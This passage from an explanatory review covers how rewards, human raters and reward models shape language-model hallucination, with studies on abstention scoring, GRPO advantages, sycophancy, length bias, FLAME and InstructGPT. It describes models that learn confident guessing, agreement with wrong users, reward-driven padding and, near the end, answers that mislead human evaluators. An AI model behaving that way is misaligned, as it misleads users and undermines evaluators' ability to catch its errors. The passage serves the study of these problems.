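Kalai and colleagues propose changing the mainstream benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Each question would include a confidence target $t$ and an instruction to answer only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty for an error would be $t/(1-t)$ points, which is the threshold formula solved for $c$. This gives 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which appears to be a slip.) A single model could then do well at every target by guessing when the penalty is small and abstaining when it is large.

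To test the proposal, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered every model's accuracy, and GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though GPT-5's right answers minus its wrong ones rose from 5 to 28 per 100 questions. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero penalty, however, the researchers replaced abstention with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers, which makes that result less impressive.

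Stating the penalty did not make the models well calibrated. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the two-answer method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The proposal has other limits. Users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could learn to follow stated penalties on tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. The three grades also don't account for a hedged answer or one that omits a doubtful detail. According to IBM Think, Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful. Soule also expects hallucinations to continue whatever the benchmarks reward, and wants separate tools to check models' claims against evidence.

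The essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* puts more of the blame for guessing on pretraining. It argues that next-word prediction teaches a model to guess all the time, and that later training reduces the guessing to a level companies accept. This is compatible with the theorem, and Kalai and colleagues agree that later training reduces many errors. The essay overstates its case in saying that pretraining doesn't punish wrong guesses, since any probability the model puts on a wrong word is unavailable for the right one. But next-word training requires a prediction at every step, whether or not the model has any basis for one. Vempala told IBM Think that changing pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less might harm overall performance, because researchers don't fully understand why next-word prediction works so well.

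### Two reward values or three

The same incentives appear in the advantages that GRPO computes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a two-valued reward (+1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else) with a three-valued one (+1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong). If a model samples one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-valued reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

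The same calculation for groups of eight answers gives the following advantages.

| Group | Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 abstained, 4 wrong | Two-valued | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Three-valued | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 right, 2 abstained, 2 wrong | Two-valued | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Three-valued | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 4 abstained, 4 wrong | Two-valued | – | 0 | 0 |
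| | Three-valued | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Scoring failures as 0 instead of −1 would not change the two-valued rows, because GRPO standardises the scores within each group. Whenever a group contains a right answer, the two-valued reward penalises abstentions as much as errors.

With a three-valued reward, the formula gives abstaining a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group, and a negative one when they are outnumbered. This is the same 50% threshold, applied to the share of the model's sampled answers that are right instead of to its confidence. The penalty is therefore narrower than *TruthRL* describes, since the paper says abstention is penalised in every group with a right answer. If the model never samples an "I don't know", a three-valued reward works no better than a two-valued one.

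### The best response to a reward on one question

GRPO's advantages give the direction of a single update. With the KL penalty, perfect training would end at $\pi^*$, the reweighted model from Shapira and colleagues' theorem. In $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}/Z$.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. For any distribution $q$, the training objective can be rewritten as

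$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $q$ equals $\pi^*$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this result holds for both RLHF and RLVR.

Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, a 50% chance of answering wrongly and a 20% chance of abstaining. With $\beta = 1$, a reward of one point multiplies a response's weight by $e$, about 2.72. If only correct answers earn the point, the weights become 0.82, 0.5 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum gives the first result below.

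| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 1 for anything free of error, 0 for a wrong answer | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| +1 right, 0 abstained, −1 wrong | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Rewarding only right answers reduces errors from 50% to 33%. Abstentions fall in the same proportion, so the hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it, wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, stays at 71%. Rewarding anything free of error leads to fewer errors and more abstentions than rewarding only right answers, but also to fewer right answers. The three-valued reward does best on accuracy here partly because it puts two points between right and wrong instead of one, which has the same effect on those two outcomes as halving $\beta$.

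With a very small $\beta$, rewarding only right answers would make the model right every time. Rewarding any response without an error would also eliminate errors, but the model would be right 60% of the time and abstain 40% of the time, in proportion to the starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, which is the starting model with every unacceptable answer removed.

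Without the KL penalty, the 60–40 mix has no advantage over any other distribution that always earns the point, so a model that always abstains scores as well as one that is always right. This is Soule's worry in mathematical form. Dymetman also argues that a small penalty may not be enough if the network can't represent the filtered model exactly. In a toy example with five possible answers, three of them acceptable, one candidate distribution stays close to the filtered model and gives an acceptable answer 93% of the time. Another gives an acceptable answer 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once $\beta$ is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective, even though it has lost most of the variety.

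### From one question to many

On a single question, then, rewarding only right answers doesn't make the model answer wrongly more often. If this reward makes a model guess more in general, it must be because training on some questions changes its answers to others.

Extending the example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model meets new questions of the same difficulty, about facts its training didn't cover. Training can't have taught it those answers, but it may have changed how often the model attempts one. Before training, the model attempts 80% of the questions and gets 37.5% of those attempts right. If right answers earn one point and wrong answers and abstentions earn none, an attempt earns 0.375 points on average. If the model can change only how often it attempts an answer, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ is to attempt 85% of questions. Errors then rise from 50% to 53% of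 all responses, and abstentions fall from 20% to 15%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model attempts more than 99% of questions and gets 62% of all questions wrong.

The three-valued reward has the opposite effect. An attempt now earns −0.25 points on average, so with $\beta = 1$ the model attempts only 76% of questions and errors fall to 47%. The effects differ because a 37.5% chance of being correct is above the other reward's threshold of 0 but below this reward's threshold of 50%.

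Real models may not behave like either example. A model may have some internal signal of whether it knows an answer, and training could teach it to rely on that signal, so that it guesses less on obscure questions and still answers familiar ones. It could also learn to abstain only on questions that resemble those in training, or become so cautious that it withholds answers it knows. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, the two-valued reward drove abstention almost to zero, which is consistent with a crude habit of always answering. The formulas can't be used to predict when a model will learn that habit, because they treat each question separately.

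## What human raters and reward models favour

If a reward improves accuracy only to the extent that its scores track accuracy, researchers can learn a lot by comparing the scores from people or reward models with an independent check of the same answers. The scores usually favour accurate answers, but they also favour confident wording, agreement with the user and, especially in older reward models, length.

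### Confident errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most written by language models. Other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

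The workers also struggled to judge factual accuracy separately from a text's other qualities. Some texts answered a different request from the one shown, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. Workers still marked them as having more factual errors and self-contradictions. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged both accuracy and coherence.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write cautiously or authoritatively. The researchers labelled some of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of texts with each kind of error, excluding refusals.

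| Style | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Self-contradictions: crowd | Self-contradictions: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The crowd ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers, so a reward based on the crowd's marks would favour the style with the most factual errors. The researchers labelled only about 60 texts per style, so the differences between their three error rates are uncertain. They also knew the hypothesis. But chance is unlikely to explain why the crowd reported so few errors in the authoritative texts. Style had no significant effect on how often the crowd marked self-contradictions, which were rare in all three styles.

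Reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five tended to score a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards a language model for leaving out expressions of doubt, even when its answer is correct.

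### Agreeable falsehoods

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. People were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views and responses that were truthful. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

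The researchers then compared three kinds of reply to 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous: a bare correction like "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time, partly because a bare correction is unhelpful. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable paragraph higher 45% of the time.

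Crowd workers, who saw only the explained correction and a paragraph agreeing with the misconception, also mostly chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was severe because a model instructed to deceive had written the agreeing paragraphs, each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a reward model, and the workers were told not to look anything up.

Newer work suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than these results might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own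 questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some datasets reward agreement with users who are wrong, but people don't seem to prefer flattery in general.

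Fein and colleagues found a clearer problem in reward models. They tested each model only on questions where it had picked the right answer without a suggestion from the user, so a lack of knowledge couldn't explain any errors. When they added a wrong suggestion, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain in reward during training comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets, then grouped the answers from before and after training into narrow length bands. Any rise in reward within a band must come from something other than length. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models simulating human raters compared the trained models' answers with those of the supervised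 fine-tuned (SFT) model.

| Dataset and source of preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange, upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, synthetic | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The simulated raters may favour long answers, but that wouldn't fully explain the result. The longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptively to reach the target length.

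The longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The models were unsure about most training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. A reward model can apparently exaggerate a slight human bias because length is much easier to learn than quality. A longer answer with the same factual precision contains more false claims, though these results don't measure accuracy directly.

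Developers have since tried to correct this bias, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models school maths problems, each with a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong answer. The oldest model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones penalised wordiness, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a wordy correct one. Length is one of several surface features involved. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also studies biases involving the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

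Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations separately over hedged and plain answers, then removed the direction of the difference from the activations before computing the score. This greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, and the same method worked for length. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than a point. The method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong had side effects, such as reducing agreement with users who were right.

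### Testing reward models on facts

Some benchmarks directly measure whether a reward model scores true answers above false ones. The chat part of *RM-Bench* (2024) has 183 items that pair a GPT-4o answer with a version containing planted factual errors, and people verified both. The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 475 prompts from real users. Each prompt has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers contain natural mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle errors.

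The best factuality score among the leading models in the original results was 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the benchmark overall, scored 84.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, scored 67.4%. These models can detect many falsehoods, but even the best one picked an inaccurate answer for about one prompt in eight. The true error rate may be higher, because the developers used an answer only if two language models gave it the same label, which probably excluded many errors that language models find hard to spot. A high score also doesn't rule out other biases, since the Skywork model favoured the user's wrong answer 31% of the time in Fein and colleagues' test.

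*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) plants a false statement at different points in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to test whether a reward model still detects it. JudgeBench, which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses, has 620 pairs of responses and emphasises both factual and logical correctness, so a single score on it can't separate knowledge of facts from the ability to spot a bad inference.

### Facts the reward model does not know

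A reward model that has no information about Clara Voss still has to score her biography. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, investigated whether such scores tend to be too high or too low. They hypothesise that a model can't easily learn the right output for each unfamiliar training example, so it learns one "blind guess" that fits those examples best on average. It would then give this guess for any unfamiliar input.

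To test this, they trained reward models to output 1 for correct quiz answers and 0 for wrong ones. Half the answers to familiar questions were correct. In one version of the training data, all the answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, and in the other they were all wrong. On new unfamiliar questions, the scores drifted towards 1 after training on the first version and towards 0 after training on the second, whether or not the answers were correct.

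As with fact checkers, wrongly accepting a claim does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose each true claim earns 2 points and each false one loses 3, the values Kang and colleagues used for long texts. If the reward model scores a false claim about Voss as true, the trained model gains 2 points for including it. When a true claim is scored as false, the trained model loses 3 points and learns to leave it out, which only makes its texts less informative.

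Kang and colleagues therefore built a "conservative" reward model, which gives low scores to unfamiliar claims. Their method takes four steps.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model to do the task, such as writing biographies.
2. Let it write answers to a set of prompts. On unfamiliar subjects, most of what it writes will be wrong.
3. Score the answers with a fact checker, in this case FActScore.
4. Train the reward model on these scores, starting from the same pretrained model. What was unfamiliar to the writer is also unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learns to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores.

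For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, which could include true facts that the smaller Llama 2 7B didn't know. The standard reward model greatly overestimated scores on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. They then used each reward model with PPO to train Llama 2 to write biographies and summaries of books and films. The two trained models produced similar numbers of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. It also produced at least as many true facts as the SFT model. For the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a town and two characters, while the model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

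This is good evidence that a reward model's errors can affect accuracy, but caution may not explain the whole gain. The conservative reward model had also trained on texts that resembled the ones it later scored. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final counts, so its errors could have affected both. The experiments cover one small model and two narrow tasks.

### Would better raters help?

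Many of these problems could come from hurried raters with no special knowledge. Sharma and colleagues' workers couldn't look anything up, so their choices are weak evidence of what informed raters would do. Hosking and colleagues' workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still reported far fewer errors than the researchers did, perhaps because they lacked time. The job paid £0.60 per pair of texts and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. The study also found that when workers looked for specific errors first, their overall ratings depended more on those errors, which suggests an easy improvement.

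Other studies also find that checking is hard. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three errors in one of two long answers. Annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in texts. The researchers reviewed 108 of these marks and judged only 45% correct.

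Careful checking can work, but it is expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators examined evidence for each claim and further annotators settled the difficult cases, at about $7.50 per claim. Two new annotators later relabelled 50 claims, and the original and both new factuality labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators received the relevant passage and didn't have to find the evidence themselves. At this price, comparing two answers with ten claims each would cost $150, and 100,000 such comparisons, as many as Singhal and colleagues took from Stack Exchange, would cost $15 million.

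Accurate labels also don't solve the problem Kang and colleagues describe. If experts correctly approve many claims that the reward model can't assess, it may learn to approve unfamiliar claims in general. Wen and colleagues found in an experiment that training can also make errors harder for human evaluators to notice.

### From biased scores to biased models

A bias in the reward does not always appear in the trained model. Shapira and colleagues proved that a reward can change how often a model does something only if the starting model sometimes does it and sometimes doesn't. For example, a penalty for "I'm not entirely sure" has no effect if the model never hedges. Fein and colleagues did not test whether trained models pick up the biases they found, and they note that the starting model and the training algorithm may also matter.

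Sharma and colleagues saw opposite trends with the same reward model. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, choosing from more answers made the chosen one less likely to repeat a user's wrong attribution of a poem. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the same kind of error became more common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier training stages probably contributed.

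Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the link more directly, using an LLM judge to provide the reward. They wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model with GRPO for 1,000 steps. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised these values. The effect is modest, given that the researchers chose values likely to produce it.

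Benchmark scores are also an unreliable guide to training results. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. But when they used 17 reward models for PPO, those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. These results are averages over nine varied tasks, so a reward model's skill at spotting false statements could still have affected factual accuracy without this showing in the averages.

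## Accuracy before and after training on human preferences

Researchers can test a model before and after training to see how the mixed preferences of raters and reward models affect its accuracy. Because SFT comes between the base model and reward training, they need to test the base model, the model after SFT and the model after reward training.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them, which produced the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the SFT model to earn high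 scores from the reward model. They gave priority to helpfulness during training but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward and the evaluation were based on somewhat different priorities.

The researchers measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, and with "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising, in which the answer should contain only information from the input. Contractors marked whether each closed-domain answer contained anything made up. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, gives separate results for the three versions.

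| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain answers with made-up content | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22% | 21% | 41% |

SFT greatly reduced made-up content, and RLHF then brought some of it back. SFT barely changed the TruthfulQA score, while RLHF nearly doubled it. Ouyang and colleagues' summary compares InstructGPT only with GPT-3 and gives InstructGPT's rate of made-up content as 21%, slightly higher than the post does. By either figure, the SFT model made up much less than InstructGPT, but readers of the summary could easily conclude that RLHF had halved the amount of made-up content.

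One plausible explanation is that raters notice some errors more easily than others. Many people know that a broken mirror doesn't cause seven years of bad luck, so a rater can quickly mark down an answer that says it does. To find an invented detail in a summary, a rater has to compare the summary with the source line by line, and the extra detail makes the summary look more thorough. If this explanation is right, the reward reflected accuracy fairly well for misconceptions but poorly for summaries.

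Both measures have weaknesses. The closed-domain measure counts a true detail that the model added from memory as made up, because it tests faithfulness to a source. It also depends on contractors noticing the additions, and raters tend to miss errors in confident prose. TruthfulQA's developers chose many of its questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But Ouyang and colleagues found that the improvement was only a couple of points smaller on the questions chosen without regard to GPT-3's answers. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

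The researchers also tried telling the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. The RLHF models tended to follow this instruction and give truthful but uninformative replies. GPT-3 was worse at this and more often stated a falsehood with confidence. In this case, training on preferences seems to have made the models more likely to abstain, at least when a user asked them to.

RLHF also lowered scores on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which measure reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a third term to the training objective:

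$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining data}}[\log \pi(z)]$$

The new term increases with the probability the model assigns to passages $z$ from its original training text, so the model continues to train on next-word prediction while it learns from the reward. Adding the term greatly reduced the losses in accuracy, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. The runs that lost accuracy already had the KL penalty, but it applied only to the training prompts and evidently didn't protect performance on other tasks.

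### GPT-4 and the loss of calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on the company's internal tests of factual accuracy. The tests covered nine categories of questions designed to be difficult for models. This result is weak evidence about the effect of reward training, because GPT-4 also had a better base model.

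The report does compare GPT-4 before and after RLHF on other tests. On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. But on the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's ability to pass exams comes mainly from pretraining. These results suggest that RLHF added little knowledge but made the model less likely to repeat a misconception when it also had the correct information. The TruthfulQA result is less certain because OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained questions from the test.

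*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the opposite effect on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the models and the two training algorithms, and SFT accounted for most of the fall. A figure caption in the paper inconsistently describes the decrease as slight. The models and training data differed from OpenAI's, so both results could be right. This test is a poor way to settle the question, because a decision tree can largely solve it without seeing the questions.

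OpenAI also reported that post-training had worsened GPT-4's calibration. The researchers used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter, A to D, on every question. They then grouped the letters by probability and calculated the share of each group that was correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched these shares, so letters with a probability of about 70% were correct about 70% of the time. The post-trained model's probabilities matched much less well.

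It would be easy to read this as evidence that RLHF made GPT-4 overconfident. One objection is that any model that has to pick an answer, such as yes or no, and earns a reward for being right will look miscalibrated on a chart like this. Suppose that on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, the base model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and "yes" is right 80% of the time. The model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. If a right answer earns one point, "yes" earns 0.8 points on average and "no" earns 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best response to this reward multiplies the weight of "yes" by $e^{8}$ and that of "no" by $e^{2}$:

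$$\pi^*(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.8\,e^{8}}{0.8\,e^{8} + 0.2\,e^{2}} \approx 99.9\%$$

The trained model now says "yes" almost every time and is right 80% of the time. The base model, if it answers at random according to its probabilities, is right only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), because it sometimes says "no" when "yes" is more likely to be right. Training has therefore improved the model's answers, even though it would look badly overconfident on the chart. A person who is 80% sure and has to answer in one word would also say "yes" every time.

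The objection seems right, within limits. In next-word prediction, the probability of writing an answer can also serve as an estimate of whether the answer is true. After reward training, it mostly reflects how well the answer scores, so the chart can't show that the model has become worse at judging what it knows. Losing that estimate still matters to anyone who used it to decide which answers to trust. The objection also doesn't apply to ordinary conversation, where the model could express uncertainty in words, such as "probably yes". Whether it does so depends on the raters and reward models, which tend to penalise hedging. OpenAI's chart doesn't cover confidence expressed in words.

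### Longer answers with more errors

RLHF can help a model give a fact instead of a misconception in short answers. The number of claims can also vary when answers are long. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how each stage of training changed the accuracy of long texts. They started from Llama 2 70B and followed a common recipe. SFT used 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, and DPO then used pairs of the model's own answers, with the SFT model judging which was better. The preferences therefore came from a language model, although that model had learned from human answers.

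The researchers scored biographies of 183 people with FActScore. The table gives the average precision and average number of claims per biography. The base model's prompt included five example biographies. The "factuality-aware" stages are Lin, Gao and colleagues' modified versions.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
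| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Factuality-aware SFT, ordinary DPO | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Factuality-aware SFT and DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, trained by Meta | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Ordinary SFT lowered precision by 8.4 points and ordinary DPO lowered it by another 2.4, so most of the loss came before the model had learned from any preferences. Meta's chat model, which was trained with RLHF, was the least precise. But Meta used its own private data for both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

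DPO had different effects on other requests. On 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, ordinary DPO raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6%. On FAVA, another set of questions that require knowledge, precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. DPO made answers longer on all three tests. On average, it added 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 unsupported ones to each biography, compared with 6.9 supported claims and 1.0 unsupported one to each FAVA answer. Precision on FAVA still fell slightly because the researchers averaged the scores of individual answers. A preference for detail thus seems to reduce precision most when the model has little accurate detail left to add, as with biographies of obscure people.

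Lin, Gao and colleagues think SFT does harm because the human answers contain facts that the model doesn't know. A model trained on such answers may learn to state things whether or not it knows them. This fits the "blind guess" hypothesis of Kang and colleagues. *FLAME* tests the idea in a smaller experiment, in which Llama 2 7B learned only to write biographies. The base model had a precision of 39.1%, which rose to 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents as it wrote. This gave the researchers two sets of biographies to use as training examples, one more accurate than the other.

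| Training of Llama 2 7B | Factual precision |
|---|---|
| SFT on its own unaided biographies | 37.9% |
| SFT on the biographies written with documents | 35.7% |
| DPO that prefers its more accurate unaided biographies to its less accurate ones | 41.6% |
| DPO that prefers biographies written with documents to unaided ones | 23.5% |

In the last row, DPO lowered precision by 12 points compared with the matching SFT model, even though the preferred biographies were more accurate on average than the rejected ones.

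Shapira and colleagues' theorem helps to explain this, since it concerns only answers that the starting model already gives. The unaided model wouldn't have written most of the biographies that were produced with documents, because it didn't have the facts. It could learn to imitate their style, which was full of names and dates, but it had to make those details up. When both answers in a pair came from the unaided model, the model could already write the more accurate one, and DPO made such answers more likely.

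For the larger model, Lin, Gao and colleagues changed both stages. A language model first sorted the instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. In the factuality-aware SFT, the model learned from the base model's own answers to the factual instructions and from human answers to the rest. In the factuality-aware DPO, the researchers added pairs of answers to the factual instructions. They sampled four answers to each instruction, scored their accuracy with an automatic checker that had access to documents, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They dropped a pair if the two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

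Together the changes raised precision on biographies from 42.3% to 47.9%. About four of the 5.6 points came from the new SFT and the rest from the new DPO. The model still followed instructions well, winning 51% of comparisons with the ordinary version on AlpacaEval. Training the ordinary SFT model only on the factual pairs produced a model with similar precision, 47.1%, but it won just 41% of comparisons. Both kinds of preference seem necessary for a model to be accurate and do what users ask.

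Some of the improvement comes from writing less about unfamiliar people. When asked about the little-known actor Marianne McAndrew, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the factuality-aware model gave a relatively short answer. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, all versions wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. None of the trained models matched the base model's precision, though the best made many more supported claims. The checker used in training also worked much like FActScore, so the two may share some errors. These models did not differ significantly on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which suggests that the test doesn't measure the kind of error that the training reduced.

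### Answers that persuade people

FActScore doesn't measure whether readers notice the errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They call this effect "unintended sophistry" because nobody asks the model to mislead anyone. Their results became well known, and other researchers later disputed them.

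The experiment used two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model answered a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program was correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average. Both datasets come with reliable answers, so the researchers could check people's judgements against them.

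They trained models of 7 billion parameters with SFT and then with PPO, using three rewards.

- For QuALITY, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 preferences in Chatbot Arena.
- Also for QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from about 8,500 human judgements of answers and arguments.
- For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

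The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the answers from before and after RLHF. The readers had the full passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice and earned more for correct judgements.

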